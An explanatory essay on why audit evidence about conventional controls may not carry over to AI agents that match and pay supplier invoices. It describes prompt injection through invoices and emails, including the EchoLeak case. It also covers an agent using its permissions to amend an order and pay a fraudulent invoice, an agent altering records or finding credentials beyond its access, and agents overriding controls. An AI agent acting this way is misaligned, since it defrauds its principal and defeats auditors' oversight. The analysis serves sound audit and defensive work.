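# When audit assurance fails to transfer from conventional systems to autonomous agents

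## What an audit assures and what changes when an AI agent takes over the work

An audit is an independent examination of something that one party has prepared and others rely on, most often a company's financial statements. It provides assurance, which is justified confidence that the subject meets stated criteria. Assurance is expensive to produce, so auditors reuse it where the rules allow. They may take last year's test of a control, another firm's report about a supplier or a certificate the supplier holds, and apply its conclusion to a new year, system or organisation. This transfer is sound as long as the old and new cases are alike in the ways that matter. Companies have begun to use AI agents for bookkeeping and payments, which puts that likeness in doubt. An agent can take over a task without any change to the task's name, its place in the procedure manual or the good test results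 already on file.

### Reasonable assurance

In a financial audit, the subject is the set of financial statements, and the criteria are the accounting rules that management had to follow in preparing them. Evidence is any information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, from invoices and bank letters to the auditor's own test results. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the statements follow the rules in all material respects, meaning that they are free of errors large enough to change a reader's decision. *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), in which Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) adopts the international standard, describes the purpose of an audit as raising the confidence of the people who use the statements. The opinion does not cover whether the company will survive or how well its managers run it.

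Auditors call their assurance "reasonable", meaning high but not absolute, and the AUASB gives several reasons why it falls short. Accounts contain estimates, which checking cannot make certain. Managers may withhold information, documents may be forged, and auditors have no power of search. They also have to finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, so they test samples and focus on the areas where they expect problems. Most of the evidence they collect is persuasive rather than conclusive.

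In the United States, the auditors of many listed companies also give an opinion on whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the year-end. They follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates them. The standard's model report, and therefore every such opinion, includes a warning that a conclusion about controls may not hold in later periods, because conditions may change or people may stop complying.

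### Controls, their design and their operation

A control is a rule, check or procedure meant to prevent an error or detect it in time. Some controls are manual, such as a manager reviewing and signing a list of payments. Others are application controls, which are checks inside a program, such as matching each invoice to an order before payment. General IT controls govern who may change a program, who has access to it and how the computers run. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) describes their purpose as supporting the continued operation of the automated checks. A matching rule that worked in March still works in November if nobody changed the program in between, and the general IT controls are the auditor's reason for believing the program stayed the same.

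The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, because programs do not get tired, go on holiday or approve things without checking them. The expectation applies only if the relevant general IT controls are effective, and the rules for reusing an earlier test of an automated control depend heavily on that condition.

Auditors assess both the design and the operation of a control. A control is well designed if it would stop or catch material errors when competent people with the right authority perform it as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do perform it that way day to day. A control that matches invoices to orders but never checks deliveries is badly designed, because the company will pay for goods that never arrived even if the check is run every time. A well-designed control can still fail in operation, for example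 if someone switches it off for all of August.

Auditors examine a control's operation through a test of controls, which checks whether the control worked in practice. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* (2016) directs them to find out how the company applied the control, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means". The PCAOB ranks the available methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily yield, from weakest to strongest: asking staff (which is never enough alone), watching the work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. A control may count as effective despite an occasional deviation, meaning an instance in which it did not work as prescribed.

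### The audit risk model

Auditors test controls partly because good controls let them do less checking of their own. The audit risk model expresses the trade:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk (IR) is the risk that such a misstatement arises, before considering controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's controls neither prevent it nor catch it in time. Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss it too. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines all four but gives no formula. The formula that multiplies IR, CR and DR to get AR appears in teaching material such as aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment*. An older standard, which the PCAOB has archived, gives the reasoning behind it, which is that an audit goes wrong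 only if several adverse events occur together.

The auditor sets a target for AR, assesses IR and CR, and solves for DR. Suppose the target is 5%. The auditor takes IR as 1, which assumes that without controls a material error would certainly arise, and puts CR at 0.2 because earlier tests of the controls went well. Then

DR = 0.05 / (1 × 0.2) = 0.25

The auditor can accept a one-in-four chance that direct checks of the transactions miss a material error, and plans a fairly light sample. Now let the true control risk be 0.8. The auditor doesn't know this, so the sample stays as it was, and

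AR = 1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

The risk of a wrong opinion is 20%, but the auditor believes it is 5%. Getting back to the 5% target would require a detection risk of 6.25%, and therefore much more checking.

The decimals should not be given too much weight, because the AUASB regards assessing risk as a matter of judgement, not precise measurement. It notes only that some auditors find a mathematical model useful in planning. The direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures, though. An auditor who trusts a control checks less, so when that trust is misplaced, the company's control and the auditor's checks are both weak.

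The FRC and the PCAOB provide some protection against this by requiring direct checks on material items however good the controls look. But a clean result from those checks does not show that the assessment of 0.2 was right, since under both sets of rules the absence of detected errors is not evidence that a control works. Multiplying the risks also assumes that DR is the chance of missing errors that have already got past the controls. If one cause can defeat both the controls and the auditor's checks, 0.25 is too low. For example, a forged delivery note that gets past a company's matching process will be in the file when the auditor arrives, along with a note that the invoice matched.

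### An agent takes over the invoices

A hypothetical company has a pre-tax profit of $20 million and pays 200,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging $500 each. These payments total $100 million, five times the profit, and all go through a single process. For years, a fixed program compared each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. If all three agreed, the program cleared the invoice; otherwise, it stopped and a person resolved the mismatch. The auditors tested this matching process and found it effective. The company has since replaced the program with an AI agent that matches the documents, resolves mismatches and releases the payments.

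An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) lists an agent's parts as a model, a memory and a set of tools, and uses the same three-way match as its example. In KPMG's more elaborate version, several agents match documents, research discrepancies and write to the vendor, and the resolved case then goes to a person for final approval, a step the company here has dropped.

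The company has also made the agent's output part of its own evidence that the control works. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) distinguishes between using AI and relying on it as evidence. COSO, the committee behind the internal control framework that US companies commonly use, commissioned the guidance. If AI suggests matches and an employee performs the match again, on all the items or a sample, the company is not relying on the AI. If management depends on the AI's output to show that the control works, the company is relying on it, and the output has to meet the usual standard of evidence. Here, the company is relying on the agent because nobody redoes the match. Many other companies also use AI somewhere in their accounts. *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, from the association Financial Executives International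 (FEI), reports its use in journal entries, the financial close and the analysis of variances.

The old program returned the same answer when given the same invoice twice, but an agent may not. Emett describes generative AI as probabilistic and able to be wrong while appearing confident, and suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to move from pass or fail towards ranges of tolerable error. Auditors already use sampling to deal with variation in people's work, and its usual limits apply here too. An agent that mishandles 2% of exceptions still has about a 60% chance of getting through a test of 25 independent cases without a failure. The larger problem is that an agent can vary as a person does while handling as much work as a program. A careless clerk affects only that clerk's share of the work, whereas a flaw in the model can affect any of the 200,000 invoices. KPMG makes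 a similar point about teams of agents that share a model, which lack the checks that differences between people provide.

An agent also has a wider choice of actions than the fixed program, which could only clear an invoice or stop it. An agent with an invoice for 120 units and a delivery record for 100 might pay for 100, ask the supplier for a credit note, search for a second delivery, or alter the delivery record so that the figures agree. Only some of these are acceptable. KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes and override controls to complete a task. A test of how accurately the agent matches documents does not measure what it does when they don't match.

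An agent also depends on text, some of which comes from outside the company. The prompt, the written instruction that sets the agent's task, does work that program code used to do, so anyone who can edit it can change the control by rewriting a sentence. Emett therefore wants prompts to have owners, version histories and approvals, as other system settings do, and companies already know how to manage these. Invoices and suppliers' emails are harder to control. The old program compared amounts and order numbers and ignored the rest of the page. An agent reads the other text too, so a supplier that stands to gain from a wrong payment can use prompt injection, which means including a line worded as an instruction to the agent, to steer the approval.

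Finally, the model may change even if the company changes nothing. An outside supplier that runs the model can update it, and the company's own log of program changes may show no entry. Emett describes a legal team that used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team's quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But a quarter is a long time in accounts payable, because the company above pays 50,000 invoices in that period. Some companies may not know that they have a model to monitor. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which speaks for US audit firms, warns that "invisible AI" inside everyday business software can influence financial reports without the company's knowledge.

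### Three conditions for transfer

US securities regulators have shown little appetite for special rules on any of this. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting*, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission point practitioners to existing frameworks, COSO's among them, and speak of issuing reminders. What carries over to an agent is therefore a question for the general standards. Reduced to essentials, they allow evidence about one case to support a conclusion about another on three conditions:

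1. The control is the same.
2. It faces the same risk.
3. It works in the same circumstances.

This list condenses requirements that appear in different places and in different words. No standard sets out the list itself, so an auditor would have to cite the original requirements.

The most familiar condition is that the control has stayed the same. The AUASB lets auditors use evidence from previous audits only after they determine whether anything has changed that may affect its relevance, and the FRC requires them to check this by observation or inspection as well as by asking questions. The PCAOB has auditors consider, as part of assessing risk, whether the volume or nature of the transactions has changed. When the evidence is another firm's report on a supplier, they must also consider how the controls in that report relate to the company's own.

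Changes in circumstances are the easiest to overlook, because the control itself can stay the same. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated check whose designer assumed that a file would hold only positive amounts. If the company later begins to post credits, which are negative, the unchanged check no longer works. The FRC likewise tells auditors to consider whether the lack of a change in a control has become a risk.

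The old test of the invoice match fails on every count, because the program is gone, instructions hidden in an invoice are a danger it never faced, and the system that resolves exceptions now also releases the money. Suppose instead that the company had kept the program and given the agent only the exceptions, along with permission to edit purchase orders. The program would be the same one the auditors tested, and it would still reject any invoice that didn't match the purchase order. But the agent could edit the order to match the invoice, and an auditor who checked only whether the code had changed would miss the problem.

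Last year's test of how the warehouse counts incoming goods carries over better, because the same people count the same kinds of goods in the same way and the agent only reads the result. If the agent has no permission to alter delivery records, the auditor can treat that test much as before.

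## Reusing an earlier test of an automated control

An earlier test is easiest to reuse when the control is a fixed program. If the program stopped every invoice without a purchase order last year and has not changed since, testing it again would probably give the same result. US and international standards therefore let auditors replace some repeat tests with proof that the program has not changed. That proof is harder to get for an AI agent, because an outside supplier may change the model without telling the company. It is also less useful, because even an unchanged agent can handle the same invoice differently on different days.

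### Benchmarking under the US standard

The PCAOB calls this method benchmarking and describes it in AS 2201. The auditor tests an automated control directly, and that test becomes the baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, provided that the general IT controls are effective and the auditor keeps testing them. The auditor must also verify that the control has not changed since the baseline. The evidence needed for this depends partly on how strictly the company controls program changes.

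Auditors can benchmark only entirely automated controls because, according to the PCAOB, these generally don't break down through human failure. If a program lists the invoices that fail to match and a clerk decides what to do about each one, the auditor can benchmark the listing but not the clerk's decisions.

An unchanged program can still produce wrong results if the data it uses changes. The PCAOB's example is a calculation of interest income that relies on a table of rates. If someone types 0.5% into the table instead of 5%, the calculated income is a tenth of what it should be, even though the code hasn't changed. The auditor therefore has to consider the files, tables and settings that a control uses as well as its code.

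Some controls suit benchmarking better than others. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether they can match the control to a defined program, how often the application changes, and whether the company has a reliable report of when it compiled the programs in use. Compiling turns the code a programmer writes into the form a computer runs. If the compilation date is earlier than the baseline test, the program running today should be the one the auditor tested. Benchmarking can work especially well for purchased software that is very unlikely to change, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers see or alter the source code.

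The auditor has to establish a new baseline eventually, but the PCAOB sets no fixed interval. The timing depends on the strength of the IT controls, any known changes to the program, the results and dates of related tests, and how much harm an error would do. It also depends on whether the business has changed in a way that affects the control. The PCAOB illustrates this with the check described earlier, which assumed only positive amounts. Suppose the check stops any batch of payments that totals more than $100,000. Once credits enter the file, a batch with $130,000 of payments and $40,000 of credits totals $90,000 and goes through. The control fails even though the program is unchanged, as its old compilation date and empty change log confirm.

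Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026, but they concern other paragraphs and leave the benchmarking rules alone.

### The three-year limit in ISA 330

The international rules are in ISA 330, the standard on how auditors respond to the risks they have identified. The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* (2016), requires auditors to test a control again if they find a change that affects the relevance of last year's test. A change in how a system adds up or calculates data would require a new test, but a change that lets it produce an extra report probably would not.

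If nothing relevant has changed, the auditor must still test the control at least once in every third audit. The auditor must also test some controls every year, which prevents testing them all in one year and none in the next two. The PCAOB's benchmarking rules have no such limit. It is useful because auditors tend to keep last year's ratings even when they are free to revise them.

If a control addresses a significant risk, meaning one the auditor judges to need special attention, the FRC requires the auditor to test it in the current period rather than rely on an earlier test. For other controls, the gap between tests should shrink as the risk or the reliance on the control grows. The gap should also be shorter when general IT controls are weak, when the control has a large manual element, or when staff changes affect how people apply it.

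Automated controls need less testing because of what the FRC calls the "inherent consistency of IT processing". The FRC expects an automated control to work consistently unless someone changes the program or the permanent data it uses. Once the auditor has established that the control works, the remaining tests can concentrate on changes. The auditor might check that every change went through the approval process and that the company is running the authorised version.

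A fixed program also handles all invoices of one kind with the same lines of code. If it stops one invoice because the quantity is higher than on the delivery record, the auditor can read the code and see that it will stop any other invoice with the same discrepancy. One test can therefore cover thousands of transactions. An auditor checking a clerk's work needs to test a sample.

### Benchmarking the invoice agent

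Suppose the auditors of the company with 200,000 supplier invoices tested its new agent directly in the first year and found no errors. In the second year, they want to use that test as a baseline.

The agent seems to qualify because it is entirely automated, but an auditor who relies on that is applying the PCAOB's rule where the reason for it doesn't hold. The rule rests on the expectation that automation removes the kind of lapses people make. An agent doesn't get bored, but it can misread a table or accept a bad excuse for a missing delivery, and it may do so on one invoice and not on the next.

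The agent also fits poorly with the idea of a defined program. In the old system, a programmer could point to the lines that compared the invoice with the order. How the agent handles a short delivery depends on the prompt, the tool descriptions, the documents it is given and the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training). The auditor can name the model and read the prompt, but nobody can point to the part that performs the match.

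An automated control's stability depends on who can change it. When a company buys ordinary software without access to the code, nobody at the company can tamper with the control, which supports benchmarking. The customer of a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, has no access to the code either, but the supplier can change the product overnight without the customer installing anything. The lack of access then keeps the customer from seeing what has changed.

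A compilation date is a poor record of changes to an agent. It may reflect changes to the software that connects the model to the payment system, but not edits to the prompt or updates to the supplier's model.

That leaves the data, which in the PCAOB's example is a rate table that an employee updates and a reviewer can check. An agent with a memory may update its own data. After a few split shipments from one supplier, it might store a note that this supplier always delivers in two parts, and then approve the next short delivery because of the note. The agent is then applying a rule that did not exist when the auditors tested it, even though nobody has changed the program, the prompt or the model, or asked for approval of anything.

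### When the supplier changes the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change of this kind to one of its own hosted models, GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model too agreeable. Its tests before the release and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. An agent that agrees with people more readily is a poor judge of a vendor's explanation for a missing delivery note, and the invoice company makes about 1,600 payments in three days.

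Behaviour can also change when the model does not. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, faults that intermittently worsened answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users complained, but Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problem they described.

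Neither report concerns payments or measures any effect on a company's accounts, but both pose a problem for an auditor who relies on change records. A customer of Claude Sonnet 4 would have seen the same model name throughout August. An auditor who did all that the standards ordinarily require, by asking management about changes, reading the company's log and comparing version numbers, would have found no change.

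### What a pinned version restores

A company can reply that good management takes care of much of this. Suppliers often offer dated versions of a model, and the company can pin its agent to one of them instead of always using the newest. It can store the prompt, tool permissions and settings together, require approval for each change, and record which combination handled each payment. A company that wants more control can download a model with published weights and run it on its own machines. It can then compute a digital fingerprint of the model file. Because the fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single number in the file, it is better evidence that the model is unchanged than a compilation date would be.

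This reply is correct but incomplete. Pinned versions and good logs restore most of the change record and much of the stability, and an auditor should probably not consider benchmarking an agent without them. They also make it possible to switch off the agent's memory, or to approve and log what goes into it.

For a hosted model, though, pinning a version fixes only the weights. The supplier can still change the servers, which is where Anthropic's faults arose. Pins also expire because suppliers retire old versions, and the auditor then needs a new baseline, even if the three-year limit is far off. Under the FRC's rule, if a company used substantially different controls at different times in the year, the auditor considers each one separately. The auditor of a company that moves to a new model in July may therefore have two controls to test for that year, or twelve if the company adopts a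 new version every month.

Pinning doesn't make the agent consistent either. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one partly by chance. Users can often set it to pick the most likely piece every time, but the answers may still differ. Computers round their results, and a server may group requests differently when it is busy, which changes the order of the sums and so the rounding. If two pieces are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

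A company that runs its own model can remove this source of variation, though the model will usually run more slowly. The same invoice will then get the same answer each time. But one test still can't stand for thousands of transactions, as it did with the old program, because no code shows that the agent will treat similar invoices alike. The next invoice may have a different layout, or a line saying that the remaining goods will follow on Tuesday, and either difference makes it a new input to the model.

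### How consistently agents repeat a task

How much this matters depends on how much agents vary in practice, which few researchers measured for a long time. Benchmarks for agents that operate computers mostly report single runs, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). A single run shows whether the agent was right but not whether it is consistent, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes about clinical agents.

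Researchers who repeat tasks to test an agent often use two measures. Pass@k is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. Pass^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines formally, is the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts. Pass^k is the measure that matters to an auditor, because paying a supplier the wrong amount is an error even if the agent would have got it right on another try.

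*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested how well agents find the cause of faults in computer systems, running each agent three times on every case. The agents were based on two models, the weaker Luna and the stronger Sol. The agents using Luna solved 32–36% of the cases on some runs but not others. For those cases, the result of a single test depended on luck. Most of the improvement with Sol was in consistency. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2–7 percentage points, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell to 7–8%. One agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases, so an examiner who ran only one pass could have reported any of those numbers.

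An agent may also take different steps to reach its answer each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeatedly gave agents identical instructions and recorded which software tools they called, in what order, and with what arguments (the values passed to the tool). The average consistency score was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when the order of tools was stable, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Differences in the arguments were not significantly related to success.

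There is reason to doubt that the last result carries over to payments. In many tasks an agent can word a search query in several ways and find the same record, but the arguments of a payment tool include the amount and the bank account, and each has only one right value. An auditor could still use Yagubyan's result on the order of tools. If the agent normally opens the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record before it pays, a payment for which it skipped the delivery record deserves a closer look.

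An agent's consistency on one kind of task is weak evidence of its consistency on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks, grouped under the labels "go", "divert" and "stop". Whenever GPT-6 Astra got a "stop" task right at all, it got it right on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was also more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash showed the opposite pattern. On the 18 "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got none right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11%. An auditor who has shown that an agent reliably pays correct invoices should not assume that it reliably holds back incorrect ones, which is the more important skill for a control.

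*LOGIGEN* (2026) tested a fairly small research model on simulated customer service in retail. It succeeded on 81.6% of tasks in one run but on only 56.1% in all of four runs. The figures also show how the failures were spread. If every task had had the same 81.6% chance of success on every run, independently of the others, the model would have passed all four runs on

0.816⁴ ≈ 0.44

or 44% of the tasks. The real figure is higher, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks and that the model solved many of the others every time. An older result points the same way more strongly. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one run in 2024 and on 25% in all of eight runs. Equal and independent chances would have given 2%.

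If the agent's failures are concentrated in particular kinds of invoice, such as part deliveries or credit notes, the company can identify those kinds and send them to a person. But to find them, the auditor has to test a variety of invoices rather than run one easy invoice many times.

None of these studies tested invoice matching. Most of the tasks were harder than comparing three documents, and reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer, so an agent that only matches invoices may do much better. The percentages should therefore not go into an audit file as estimates for the invoice agent. But the studies do show that results vary between runs often enough, in some models from 2026 as well as older ones, that an auditor needs evidence before assuming an agent's results will be consistent.

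### How many clean tests are enough

If the agent's results vary, the auditor needs a sample, and the size of the sample determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose the agent mishandles a share p of all payments, and the auditor picks n payments at random. The chance that all n are correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the auditor wants a clean result to be unlikely if the failure rate is as high as p. "Unlikely" here means a chance of 5% at most. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

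n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59 tests. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. The number is roughly 3 divided by p, so ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests.

The same formula also works backwards, from the number of clean tests to the highest failure rate that is still compatible with them:

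| Tests, all clean | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in 200,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 190,000 |
| 25 | 11.3% | about 22,600 |
| 59 | 4.95% | about 9,900 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 2,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 200 |

One clean test excludes only failure rates above 95%. That reading is far too pessimistic for a fixed program, which either handles a given kind of invoice correctly or doesn't, so one test is enough to show which. The auditor knows this from the code and from how computers run it, so little is left to test. The auditor lacks that knowledge about an agent, so the evidence has to come from the tests.

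The true number of failures in the 200,000 payments may well be zero, but 59 clean tests can't rule out about 9,900 with the confidence the auditor asked for. At the average of $500 per payment, that many failures would affect almost $5 million.

If one test in the sample fails, the auditor needs 93 tests instead of 59 to rule out a failure rate of 5%. The FRC lists the expected rate of deviation as a factor in how much testing a control needs. Auditors could reasonably expect no deviations from an old matching program, but they should plan for a few from an agent and decide before testing how many they will accept.

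If the company adopts a new model every month and the auditor treats each version as a separate control, ruling out a 5% failure rate for every version takes 12 × 59 = 708 tests a year, and ruling out 1% takes 3,588. At ten minutes each, 3,588 tests take almost 600 hours. The company can reduce this work by keeping a set of test invoices with known answers and running it automatically after every change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* describes running each task several times under both the old and the new conditions and comparing the results task by task. This helps because an overall average can stay the same while the agent gets better at foreign currencies and worse at credit notes.

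### Related and hostile invoices

The formula assumes that the auditor picks payments at random from all those the conclusion is meant to cover, which may not be true of a convenience sample. Suppose the auditor tests ten invoices from each of six suppliers, and the agent either handles a supplier's layout or doesn't. Sixty clean tests then count as only six independent ones. Even if the auditor chose the six suppliers at random, six clean results are compatible with failure on up to 39% of suppliers.

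Drawing at random from the whole year's payments solves that problem, but the sample can still miss short-lived faults. If a faulty update affects the agent for one week, about 3,850 of the 200,000 payments fall in that week, and a random sample of 59 has a 32% chance of including none of them. If the auditor takes the whole sample in March and the fault comes in August, the sample is certain to miss it. This is the weakness of using one test as a baseline for a hosted model. The sample describes the payments in the period it came from, and the auditor can extend the result to a later period only if nothing has changed.

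Hostile invoices are rarer and more dangerous. Suppose 20 invoices out of 200,000 contain hidden instructions to the agent, and the agent obeys all of them. A random sample of 59 would have a more than 99% chance of including none of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is still correct, since 20 in 200,000 is only 0.01%. But it applies to the number of failures, not the money lost, and a fraudulent invoice can exceed the $500 average. A supplier that finds wording that works can also reuse it on a larger invoice next month or pass it on to others, so the past failure rate is a poor guide to the future rate.

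The auditor can deal with this partly by writing hostile invoices and testing them as a separate group. If the agent resists 59 randomly chosen examples of one type of attack, the familiar 5% limit on the failure rate applies to that type, but not to types nobody has thought of yet. If the auditor judges the danger to be a significant risk, the FRC's rule already prevents reliance on an earlier year's test, however large the sample.

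### The proposed revision of ISA 330

Standard-setters are now looking at the assumption that automated controls are consistent. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, listed companies' growing use of technology as an issue in its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025). Auditors and others had asked for clearer guidance on how to respond to the risks, and the board gave most of this work high priority. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 330 for comment, together with revisions of two related standards.

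The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the draft of the new ISA 330, which would make clear that using evidence from a previous period may be appropriate. The draft would also add guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls, and the IAASB asks for views on that guidance by 15 December 2026. According to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), the board plans to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027 and leave at least 18 months before they apply. For a company whose financial year begins in January, they would first apply to the audit of the 2030 accounts at the earliest.

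Another part of the draft, which may matter more for agents, would remove the requirement to check every material class of transactions directly and make explicit that tests of controls alone can sometimes be enough. For that, the risk must not be significant (near the upper end of the scale before considering controls), and the controls must reduce it to an acceptably low level. The IAASB says its wider use of control tests would help auditors judge when such tests are an appropriate response.

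Routine supplier payments could plausibly be treated this way. Suppose an auditor assesses the inherent risk at 0.3 and the control risk at 0.15. Without direct checks, the detection risk is 1, so the audit risk is 0.3 × 0.15 × 1 = 4.5%, just under a 5% target. If the agent has changed since its baseline and the true control risk is 0.8, the audit risk is 24%. Under the present rules, the auditor would at least look at some of the payments and might notice the problem.

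## Controls designed for people and fixed software: access, approval, separation of duties and logs

Auditors can sometimes test controls instead of checking payments directly, which makes it more important to know what those tests prove. Companies that use agents usually keep some of their existing controls. *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) names human approval, logging and role-based access as likely ones. Accounts departments also use separation of duties, dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. Auditors know how to test all four, and many companies have years of good results on file. But auditors test them by examining records, such as a list of permissions or a logged approval, which are fair evidence about a human employee but can be poor evidence about an agent.

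Suppose the company with 200,000 invoices now has all four controls around its agent. A supplier sends the company an invoice for 120 pumps at $150 each, or $18,000. The company ordered and received 100 pumps, so it owes $15,000. A line below the total states that the buyer agreed to 120 pumps in a phone call, which never took place, and that the last 20 will follow.

### Access

Access controls limit what each account can read and do. To test them, an auditor compares the system's list of accounts and permissions with each account holder's duties. The auditor also checks that a manager approved the permissions and that the company closed the accounts of people who left. All this assumes that the holder knows what each permission is for. A clerk who is allowed to amend purchase orders knows that the permission is for correcting typing errors and making agreed changes, and risks dismissal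 for using it to make a bad invoice look right.

There is a good reason for each of the agent's permissions. It can amend orders because buyers do change quantities, clear a mismatch because suppliers do split deliveries, and submit payments because that is its job. When the pump invoice arrives, the agent raises the order to 120, clears the 20 missing pumps as "balance to follow" and submits $18,000 for payment. Reviewers checking the agent's access find nothing wrong because every step is on the approved list.

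Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorisation failure. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the violation becomes visible only when someone traces the attachment back to the invoice rows. To do this, the researchers built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of the violations in a test set that mixed cumulative cases with simpler ones.

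An access list may also omit credentials that an agent can find for itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that found credentials this way after a login error. Anyone who can send an agent a document also has some influence over how it uses its permissions. In June 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security had shown that one malicious email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything, according to VentureBeat. A review of users' permissions would not have revealed the flaw. Microsoft is working on a control that lets customers stop Copilot from processing outsiders' emails, but in November 2026 it postponed the general release from January 2027 to June 2027.

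Customers can also restrict the data itself by labelling an email confidential and setting a data loss prevention policy meant to keep Copilot from processing items with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these restrictions. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in its advisory of 3 February, according to Office365ITPros. Its article *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January, but it is unclear whether the fault began that day or earlier. A support dashboard for National Health Service staff in England also carried the notice, according to a BBC report reprinted by Ada Derana. Microsoft began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault but was still rolling it out on 19 February, according to the technology news site The Stack.

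Microsoft told The Stack that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that "our access controls and data protection policies remained intact". An auditor who reviewed a customer's permissions and policy settings during those weeks would have agreed, because the settings were correct even though Copilot was processing emails that they excluded.

Asking Copilot about a labelled email is a better test than reading the settings. When Office365ITPros did this after the fix, Copilot refused to disclose the content. But the result applies only to the kind of item tested. Label-based blocking in Word, Excel and PowerPoint used to cover only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, because the software looked up a file's label through its web address. Microsoft planned to extend the blocking to files on users' own devices in mid-April (*DLP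 policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). Before then, a successful test on a SharePoint file did not show that Copilot would be blocked from processing a copy on a laptop.

### Separation of duties

When one clerk amends orders and another releases payments, fraud generally requires both clerks to collude, and a mistake has to get past both. The auditor lists pairs of conflicting permissions and checks that no account holds both permissions in any pair. This is a good test if separate accounts belong to people who judge independently.

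The company passes the separation-of-duties check by having a second agent, with its own account, release payments. But both agents run on the same model and read the pump invoice. If the first accepts the line about the phone call, the second is likely to accept it too, and by then there is also an order for 120 pumps to support it.

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails together with the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express this with a formula. If each of two checkers misses a bad invoice with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

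p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each checker misses 10% of bad invoices (p = 10%). If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of bad invoices get past both. If their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), 10% get past both, so the second check adds nothing. For a realistic value, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, which would let about 5% of bad invoices past both checkers. The judges were grading text rather than invoices, so this is only a rough guide. Two agents running on the same model would presumably be more correlated than judges from seven families.

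People don't fail independently either. Two clerks can believe the same forged delivery note, and the same manager can put pressure on both. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, which found that even separately written programs tend to fail together. So the 1% makes the old arrangement look safer than it was. But with two clerks, the company at least had two people who might think of phoning the buyer.

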